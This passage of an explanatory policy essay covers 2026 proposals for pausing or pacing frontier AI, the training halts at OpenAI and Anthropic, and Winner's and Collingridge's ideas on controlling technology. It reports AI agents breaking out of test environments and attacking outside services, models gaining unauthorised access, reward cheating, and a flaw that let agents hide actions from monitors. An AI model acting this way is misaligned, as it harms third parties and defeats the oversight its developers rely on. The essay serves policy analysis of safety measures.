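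Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a simpler proposal at a New York conference in November 2026. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks wanted an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Laboratories could still sell access to their existing models, and would spend the pause making them more reliable and secure and helping to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but he said companies had blocked them for years and something blunter was now necessary.

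### Proposals from inside the industry

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world would benefit from a way to slow or temporarily stop work on frontier models. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. According to an AFP report carried by Channels TV, the company thought a pause would require several major developers in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Anthropic planned to bring officials, scientists, advocacy groups and its competitors together to design such a system.

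Asking for a way to slow AI development is a much smaller request than asking for a slowdown. AI company employees who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* that July also made the smaller request. They wanted government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building new ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. But the group thinks the US government could require American companies to pace their work now, "with essentially no further preparation".

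In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further than the employees. One reason was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

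Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) adds that he wanted Washington to consider antitrust waivers, since competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China so that a slowdown would not let Beijing overtake the United States.

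None of this would halt training, as Amodei said. He hoped that going slower would allow an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the industry should set the pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei (2026) partly answers Karpf in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, of 30 November, by asking for a law. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although his company said in June that it wanted the option of one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, however, the law would let regulators block training, internal use or release if they found an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began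 training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models.

The most original part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei likened the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the wait has a greater effect the faster models can help produce their successors. A 90-day wait would stretch a 120-day development cycle to 210 days, which is less than double, but it would stretch a 10-day cycle to 100 days, which is ten times as long. With a 90-day wait, no company could complete more than about four cycles a year,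 however fast its models worked.

That calculation assumes that every new model triggers the wait. A company could avoid the wait by making a series of smaller improvements, none large enough to count as "much more capable", unless the law covered their combined effect. The company could also use the previous model to continue the research during a wait.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's statement. It proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable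 to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far enough beyond their understanding. Better alignment would not remove that worry, so theirs is the only one of the industry proposals that could justify a permanent ceiling.

OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people does not say where the limits should lie. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, the proposal also does not specify who would verify the limits or any penalty for a company that ignores them. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in 2023, when it suggested an inspectorate.

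| Proposal | What stops | Who must stop | What ends the halt | How outsiders check | Work in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months pass | Verifiably, by no stated method | Common safety rules |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | Not stated |
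| Draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Developers in all member states | Safe development becomes possible | Chip tracking and inspections | Existing models stay in use |
| Hardwired pause, November 2026 | Production of chips that can train models | Chipmakers worldwide | Nothing fixed (indefinite) | Locating old chips, and limits built into new ones | Approved models run on new chips |
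| Option to pause, June 2026 | Nothing yet | Major developers in several countries, together | Alignment research and society catch up | Rules still to be designed | Talks to design the system |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Nothing to end yet | Tools still to be developed | Development of those tools |
| Pacing essay, September 2026 | Nothing, but progress slows | Frontier companies | An extra year or two, it is hoped | Evaluators inside companies | Alignment and testing |
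| Pacing essay, November 2026 | Use of much stronger models to build successors, and any work regulators block | Frontier companies, by law | 60 to 90 days or longer, or adequate safeguards | Agencies, licensed testers and evaluators | Safety work |
| Capability limits, November 2026 | Progress beyond a threshold | Frontier companies, by agreement | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Shared measures, with no named verifier | Better monitoring |

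### Counting chips

Anthropic compared an agreement on AI to nuclear arms control and thought AI would be harder to police, because training is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The finished model is only a file, but the chips are easier to find, since a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones and a large training run needs a great many in one place.

Inspectors could start with the factories' production records, trace each chip's serial number to a buyer, and visit the data centres to compare the number of chips there with the number made. They could also check electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a power company will notice a customer of that size.

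Krueger writes that his team's analysis suggests governments could locate more than 99.9 percent of existing AI chips. A count that missed one chip in a thousand would leave 10,000 unaccounted for in every ten million. If those were H100s and one group had them all, running them at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days would deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 35 times the ceiling in the draft treaty and more than the estimates for GPT-4's training, but well short of the largest recent training runs. So a count that accurate could probably stop a secret project from overtaking the leading companies, but it could not guarantee that nobody broke the treaty.

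### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the owner is training a model or just running one. In most large training runs, thousands of chips continually exchange updates to the same set of numbers. Chips that answer customers' questions can work in much smaller groups. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups, which would greatly slow training but leave service to customers mostly intact.

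They could also require a log of everything the chips compute and repeat a random sample of the entries on their own machines. If an owner had falsified one percent of the log, repeating 300 entries would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one false entry. This method can't reveal work on chips that the owner never declared.

Newer training methods blur the distinction between training a model and serving customers. In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, most of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts. This looks much like serving customers when observed on the chips. An inspector would have to examine the company's software and talk to its staff to find out whether the model's answers are then used for training.

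Amodei's evaluators could learn about a training run before it started and hear from worried employees. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, and suggests using organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also can't help against a company or government that never lets them in.

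Even with good access, evaluators would struggle to enforce the waiting period. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day version, which exempts safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides where safety research ends and work on capabilities begins. Much research is both, such as a method that lets people correct a model's mistakes more reliably and so also makes the model more useful. Evaluators would need a written rule for such cases before the wait began.

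### Measuring capability

Under a ceiling on computing power, a developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it. But the ceiling would stop some harmless models, and a clever developer might build a dangerous one without reaching it. Amodei therefore prefers limits based on what a model can do, with a qualified agency setting the thresholds. Testers can examine a model only once it at least partly exists, however, and by then a thief could steal it or the company's own staff could misuse it. So a rule based on capability needs tests during training as well as at the end.

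OpenAI's preferred measure is *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. To calculate it for a passage of *N* pieces of text, testers multiply the probabilities that the model gave to each piece that actually came next, take the *N*th root of the product, and divide 1 by the result. For example, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 have a product of 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

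Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models divide text differently. If a competitor's model split the same passage into two longer pieces and also gave it a probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 16, even though it had predicted the text equally well. Companies could correct for this by averaging over characters, but they would also have to agree on a passage and keep it out of everyone's training data.

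According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. It also doesn't capture the improvement that models get from reasoning step by step, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. A company could keep a model within an agreed perplexity limit and still build a far more capable system from it. That is a serious flaw in a measure of when to stop, though OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside it.

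### A jump when the pause ends

Some critics expect a pause to cause problems once it ends, because a developer could then go straight to a much larger model. During the pause, chips would keep getting faster and cheaper, and companies would keep buying them to serve customers.

Suppose a company uses four times as much computing power for each year's model. If it kept buying chips as planned during a two-year pause, it could then train a model using sixteen times as much computing power as its last one. It would train that model on the date it originally planned, but would have skipped the four-fold model in between. That would be a poor result, because people might have learned from the smaller model what goes wrong with the larger one.

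AI Impacts, a research group, looked for jumps of this kind in other technologies and found no examples. A reader of its blog replied that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. The reader has a point, but AI progress also depends on better methods, which developers work out by training large models and seeing what works. They would do less of that during a pause.

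The objection is strongest against a plan like Hendrycks's, if the pause ever ended, because companies that still sold access to their models would have the money and the reason to buy more chips. A government could prevent the jump by letting training runs grow only gradually afterwards. OpenAI suggested a similar yearly limit on growth in 2023. Krueger's plan prevents the problem because stockpiled inference-only chips would be no use for training when the moratorium ended. Amodei's pacing largely avoids it because developers would keep building the models in between.

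### Surveillance

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, sat on the same panel as Hendrycks in November. Hodak said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

At present, a ban on the largest training runs could be enforced by inspecting the few dozen organisations in the world that could pay for one. A run on 100,000 chips takes a building with the electricity supply of a town. Inspections would be intrusive for those organisations, but ordinary people would hardly notice them, and governments already inspect banks and nuclear plants. The draft treaty would also cover much smaller groups of chips. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a few electric ovens, and many university departments own that many or could buy them.

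Hodak also benefits as time passes, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the requirement fell to a third of its previous level each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and about 15 in eight, even if the chips themselves did not improve. Inspectors would then have to check offices and eventually homes, as well as large data centres.

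The treaty would slow this trend by prohibiting the research behind it. But ideas are harder to track than chips, which are large, expensive and easy to count, so a government that wanted to stop people thinking about better algorithms would have to watch those people. Krueger's chips would reduce the need for this surveillance if they replaced nearly all other chips, but they would give somebody control over what the chips may run. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a pause of a year or two in the largest data centres, but much stronger against an indefinite pause, which Hendrycks proposed.

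### The cost of delay

A halt would also postpone any good the halted models might have done. Amodei, whose father died a few years before doctors found a cure for his disease, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of even one year would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

Hendrycks would exempt narrow scientific models and leave existing general models on sale. He also said that frontier laboratories other than Google assign very few people to healthcare, in some cases one or none, because their revenue comes from coding. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because hospitals and universities can use a general model for medicine even if its developer has nobody working on medicine, and a better model might help them more.

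A rough calculation shows how much risk reduction would justify a one-year delay. Suppose advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year for a century, and a catastrophe would forfeit all of it. The delay would lose one percent of the total benefit, so it would be justified if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. That threshold is lower if the calculation also counts the people a catastrophe would kill. Doubt that anyone would use the year well makes the delay harder to justify, which is why Amodei's question about the extra time still matters. The calculation also treats a benefit now and the same benefit later as interchangeable, but the later benefit would not help a patient who dies during the delay.

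Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if every country paused and inspectors could confirm it. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included everyone would be desirable, and complains that he asserts AI can be safe without showing why. Someone who shares Amodei's confidence will expect a pause to reduce risk by almost nothing, and will think almost any delay is not worth the lost benefits. Hendrycks and Krueger do not share that confidence, and chip inspections cannot resolve this disagreement.

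## Pauses that AI companies have carried out

The AI companies' pauses in 2026 needed no treaty, inspectors or new chips, because each company stopped only its own work. Most lasted a few weeks. They provide some evidence of whether a developer will hold back while its competitors continue. Anthropic had changed its position on that question at the start of the year.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

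Anthropic used to promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

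The company argued that if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others continue, it falls behind, and less careful developers may end up with the most capable models. The argument is coherent, but the exception is broad. Amodei said in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company following the new rule would seldom be far enough ahead to have to pause.

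Amodei made a looser promise in his November essay. He believes developers can build AI safely, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on a lead over anyone, but Amodei named no test that would change the company's mind. thezvi complained that Amodei did not explain why he expects Anthropic to notice if the belief is wrong, or to stop if it did notice.

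### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services. Early tests then suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI calls this a Critical capability, and its safety rules require stronger safeguards for models with it during development as well as before release. Some of the delay that followed therefore came from OpenAI following its existing policy.

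OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

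OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new security and safety requirements in place. These included stronger barriers between the models and the internet, and more evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had previously focused on the work it considered riskiest and missed many other runs in which models used tools.

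One of the new rules provides for very short pauses. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring takes roughly one extra unit of computing for every five that OpenAI uses to run the monitored models. This extra computing is still needed after the halt has ended, so the summer's events slowed OpenAI by somewhat more than the length of the halt.

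OpenAI offered test results as evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. It gave models very hard tasks and planted decoys, to see whether they would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI wrote these tests after the July incident and had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so the results are weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

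A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra, but nobody outside the company is known to have checked what stopped or when. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release the model. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

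### Anthropic's pauses in April and August

Anthropic also had incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in another test.

Yet in mid-August Anthropic appeared to be the company that had not stopped. It said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's halt. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revealed that the company had paused some training for several weeks after the incidents. Anthropic may well have been in the middle of that pause when it said that none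 was required. The two statements are compatible, because the pause covered only part of the training, but people following the news would have misunderstood what each company had stopped.

The August halt covered cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside testers and, briefly, by Anthropic itself. It also covered the higher-risk *environments* for reinforcement learning, which are sets of automatically scored tasks that a model practises on. Anthropic restarted its internal tests after it built a monitor that blocks attempts to break out and alerts a person, and moved high-risk tests to better-isolated systems. Outside testers had to accept a list of precautions. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of the month, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

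Anthropic concluded that it had relied on a single safeguard, setting up each test correctly, when it needed several. Its monitoring had focused on training and internal use and largely missed tests run by other organisations. It also blamed the models, which seemed to have dismissed signs that they were on the real internet and to have been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a September follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. A company's promise to stop when a model looks dangerous offers less protection if its tests can miss the danger.

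The August post also disclosed an earlier halt that had attracted little notice. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Some contained tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's private reasoning, which may teach it to hide its thinking. In April, for roughly a month, the company froze all changes to the environments it used in its main training runs. Staff tested the existing environments and rebuilt the review system. They flagged over 10 percent of the environments and returned them to use only after fixing them.

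Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Their return depended on these criteria rather than a set date, although the company wrote the criteria and judged whether teams had met them.

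The April freeze did not prevent the incidents in July, but Anthropic suspects that it prevented worse ones. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments that invited cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic sells, did nothing as severe. This is the best evidence that the work done during any of these halts reduced a risk, but it is indirect because the ordinary training mix would have contained a smaller proportion of bad environments.

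### OpenAI stops again, and shelves a model

OpenAI halted work again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. This pause was broader than the one in the summer and covered the training, evaluation and internal use of the company's most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

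NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause much better.

During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of the research environment, and they succeeded. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and some reached the live internet. Before restarting, the company fixed these problems and barred internet access for frontier training. It reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

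Other companies benefited too. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its programmers had corrected the code in February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the problem.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems they did earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their review of OpenAI's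 defences is the closest any outsider came to inspecting one of these halts, though it did not examine the halt itself.

While the September pause was still running, OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, but gives no condition under which the model might still be released.

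Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model yet, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The next version evidently did not do so often enough. OpenAI could still sell the original, so the decision meant giving up an improvement rather than its main product.

### Anthropic postpones its next model

OpenAI's halts and Anthropic's August halt followed incidents. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pre-training*, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. The delay was still in effect in early December.

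Anthropic also held back finished models. It paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic delayed full internal use of one advanced model to allow more testing and monitoring. Smaller-scale research and development continued.

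The company is using the time partly to protect its models' *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It is also improving its training data and environments, and it checks whether new training methods would make a model harder to monitor before adopting them.

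| Halt | What stopped | Length | What had to happen first | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | About a month | Staff repaired and re-certified environments | None reported |
| OpenAI, July and August | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Two weeks for most, until 28 August for the largest | New security, monitoring and alignment requirements | None reported, though the White House knew of Astra's delay |
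| Anthropic, August | Cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Better monitoring and isolation | METR to review the incidents |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after break-out tests | Reviewers had not verified earlier fixes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | No end announced | Not stated | None reported |
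| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next frontier model, and some releases | At least six weeks for pre-training | Amodei's satisfaction with safety work | None reported, though a share prospectus mentioned the delay |

### Restraint or convenience

These halts can be taken as evidence that restraint is possible. No law required them, and neither company waited for the other to agree. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and both companies moved people or computing power away from making their models more capable. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. Tech Trenches, a critic of Anthropic, quotes that claim without disputing it.

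The same blog interprets the November delay as a gesture that sacrificed little. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The postponed run would not have produced anything to sell that quarter, and the company kept selling new models in the meantime. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November.

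The blog observes that each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits that it cannot prove anyone planned this. Anthropic launched products so often that almost any announcement would have fallen near one. The complaint about the schedule is more serious, but Anthropic disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Even the blog accepts for this reason that the company moved something. The prospectus also listed the delay among the risks to investors, where a company would be unlikely to boast about it.

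The share price is poor evidence for either side. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

A better reason for doubt is that self-interest could explain most of the halts. A company whose agents have broken into other people's computers risks lawsuits and the loss of customers if it carries on unchanged. Stopping to fix the problem doesn't show that the company would stop for a danger that had not yet embarrassed it. The November delay is more informative for that reason, but better security for the weights protects Anthropic's most valuable property as well as the public. Commercial motives explain the company's work on alignment less easily, although customers also prefer a model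 that does what they ask.

Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on its purpose. Amodei called it substantial, partly because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of progress would equal losing about twelve weeks at the old pace, though the delay does not stop all progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, measures the delay against the research still to be done, and by that measure six weeks is very short. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while it seeks a deal with China.

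These pauses are also relevant to the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pledge. Both companies stopped important work while their competitors were free to continue, and neither is known to have lost its leading position as a result. That counts against the idea that a developer can never pause alone without falling behind. But the pauses were too short, and left too much work running, to show what a company would do if stopping meant falling clearly behind. Anthropic could face that choice in January if its safety work is unfinished and a competitor is selling a better model. The evaluators it has given access could then publish the date pre-training begins without revealing any of its technical secrets.

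## How Winner's remedies and AI pauses differ

Both kinds of halt are deliberate and temporary, but they affect users differently. Winner's volunteers would have given up something they used daily and written down what they missed, while Anthropic's customers kept every model they already had when the company postponed training its next one in November 2026. A person could reasonably support either halt and see no point in the other.

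### What stops, and what people learn

Most proposals to pause AI leave existing systems running because their supporters fear that more capable models could escape human control. Not training those models would prevent this, and supporters see today's models as less dangerous.

Winner distrusted debates about future technology because they let people avoid questioning the technology they already live with. A two-year pause on training could pass without anyone asking what schools and clinics use AI for. Dependence on AI might grow faster during the pause, since developers with no new models to launch would have a stronger incentive to sell their existing ones widely.

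The line between old and new is also less clear for AI than for power plants. *Refusing Educational Technology* (Shah, Stroupe and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a calculator, which a school buys once, with a chatbot, which it will probably subscribe to. The supplier can change the chatbot later, so a school that adopts this year's model has more or less agreed to use next year's too.

Supporters of a pause mainly want time for other people to make AI safer. In Winner's method, people learn from the absence of the technology itself, so a halt produces evidence even if nobody does any other research. The AI companies also learned something while they had stopped. Anthropic's staff, for example, found faulty training environments during its April freeze, but they found them by inspection, and the halt only gave them time to do it.

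Safety research would also leave some of Winner's questions open. Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, applies *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* to AI. He argues that AI already follows human values, which people have rarely examined and which are often terrible, so the problem is not a mismatch between the two. In one of his examples, a test of mortgage decisions, AI systems recommended rejecting Black applicants more often than white applicants with statistically identical records. Two more years of work on making AI behave as people intend would not satisfy Williams unless the researchers also asked whose intentions it would follow and whether those intentions were good.

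### Who stops, and who bears the disruption

Winner asked users and institutions to disconnect, whereas pause proposals are addressed to developers and states. Supporters of a pause worry about a danger that would reach even people who have never used AI, so avoiding it would not protect them. Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* (2026) makes a similar point, and adds that responsible resistance requires knowledge of the technology. It discusses Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, who promised in 2025 that the company would not support AI-generated stories or art, "Not now. Not ever". Lee may be right about art, but DC won't learn much about how AI affects a studio by refusing it permanently. People who give up a tool for a month after using it for two years can at least compare working with and without it.

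*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) argues, however, that an individual under real economic pressure would need an extreme ideological commitment to refuse AI. Institutions have more room to refuse. Shah and colleagues describe curricular, bureaucratic and administrative forms of refusal, and want schools to approach new technology with "robust caution with a readiness to refuse". They acknowledge that the spread of generative AI through society may be practically impossible to stop, but they don't think schools have to accept it for that reason.

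Unlike a school, a government can compel developers to stop, but a training pause gives ordinary people nothing to do or notice. If Winner was right about technological somnambulism, the unthinking way people let technology reshape their lives, a treaty could halt AI for ten years without leading anyone to think about how it affects them.

This difference affects how people judge disruption. Most designers of a pause try to limit the lost benefits, whereas Winner expected chaos and wanted participants to study it. An economist could count the work that Italian programmers lost during the ChatGPT block as a cost of the ban, while Winner would have wanted to interview them. Both responses make sense, but treating disruption as evidence is justified only if somebody records it and the people who suffer it had some say beforehand.

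### Collingridge's dilemma

The two remedies also act at different points in a technology's life. People can change a technology most easily before they know its effects, a difficulty that the 2008 forum faced and that Collingridge (1980) named the *dilemma of control* in *The social control of technology*. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is often deeply embedded in social and economic life. Collingridge thought the dilemma arises because people understand the material world much better than they understand the social effects of using that knowledge.

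A city council in 1905, for example, could have kept cars out of the centre with a by-law, but its members could not have foreseen the suburbs and supermarkets that cars would bring. Their successors in 1965 could see both, but by then many residents needed a car to get to work.

A training pause happens before a new model exists. This makes stopping comparatively easy, because people don't depend on the model yet, but it also means that nobody can observe the model's effects on a workplace. Research during the pause may reveal more about how models behave, which is useful for safety. A government would learn much less from it about how people will reorganise their work around a new model.

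Winner's method applies late, when a system has been in use long enough to have effects worth studying but those effects are hard to change. A school may discover, for example, that its examination board accepts only digital files, but it can't change the board's rule. A government that has paused training has the opposite problem. It has plenty of power over the next model but little idea what living with it would be like.

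AI does not fit neatly at either end of Collingridge's dilemma. Each frontier model is new, but it resembles the one before, so an attack by one generation of agents is evidence about the next. The companies and their data centres are already well established. The time between the two ends may also be short. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) connects Collingridge's argument with the *pacing problem*, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. It blames this partly on citizens, who quickly adopt new tools and expect better ones the next day, and partly on governments too dysfunctional to adapt.

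Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, draws a similar lesson from social media. In the institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, she says that regulators find it almost impossible to catch up once harmful business models are entrenched. She was opposing a very different kind of moratorium, which would have stopped American states from passing laws on AI. If AI keeps spreading while lawmaking is halted, lawmakers lose the period in which it is easy to control.

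Winner also worried about acting too late. In his Bernal lecture, he quoted Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva, the symbol of wisdom, flies only at dusk, and added that nowadays somebody would probably shoot it. He intended his citizens' panels to act early, so he had a remedy for each side of the dilemma, although he did not present them as a pair.

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that they could still correct after discovering a mistake, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Winner's 1977 recommendations included much the same rule, that people should avoid systems that leave a permanent and rigid mark on their lives. Applied to AI, the rule would favour services that an office can switch off without collapsing, and the office would have to switch services off to find out which ones qualify.

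### Risks to manage or a way to live

Winner had another objection to most technology policy, which did not depend on timing. In the last chapter of *Autonomous Technology*, he distinguished two ways of thinking about technological problems. The more common approach, which he called utilitarian-pluralist, treats technology as a source of risks and costs that laws should control. Its followers ask how much people would pay in taxes for clean rivers, or whether the noise of jets outweighs the convenience of an airport in the middle of town.

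This approach had produced environmental and consumer laws, but Winner thought it challenged very little because it accepted the main premises of ordinary liberal politics. He suspected that many regulations only put "a more elegant administrative facade" on rules that had already adapted to the machines.

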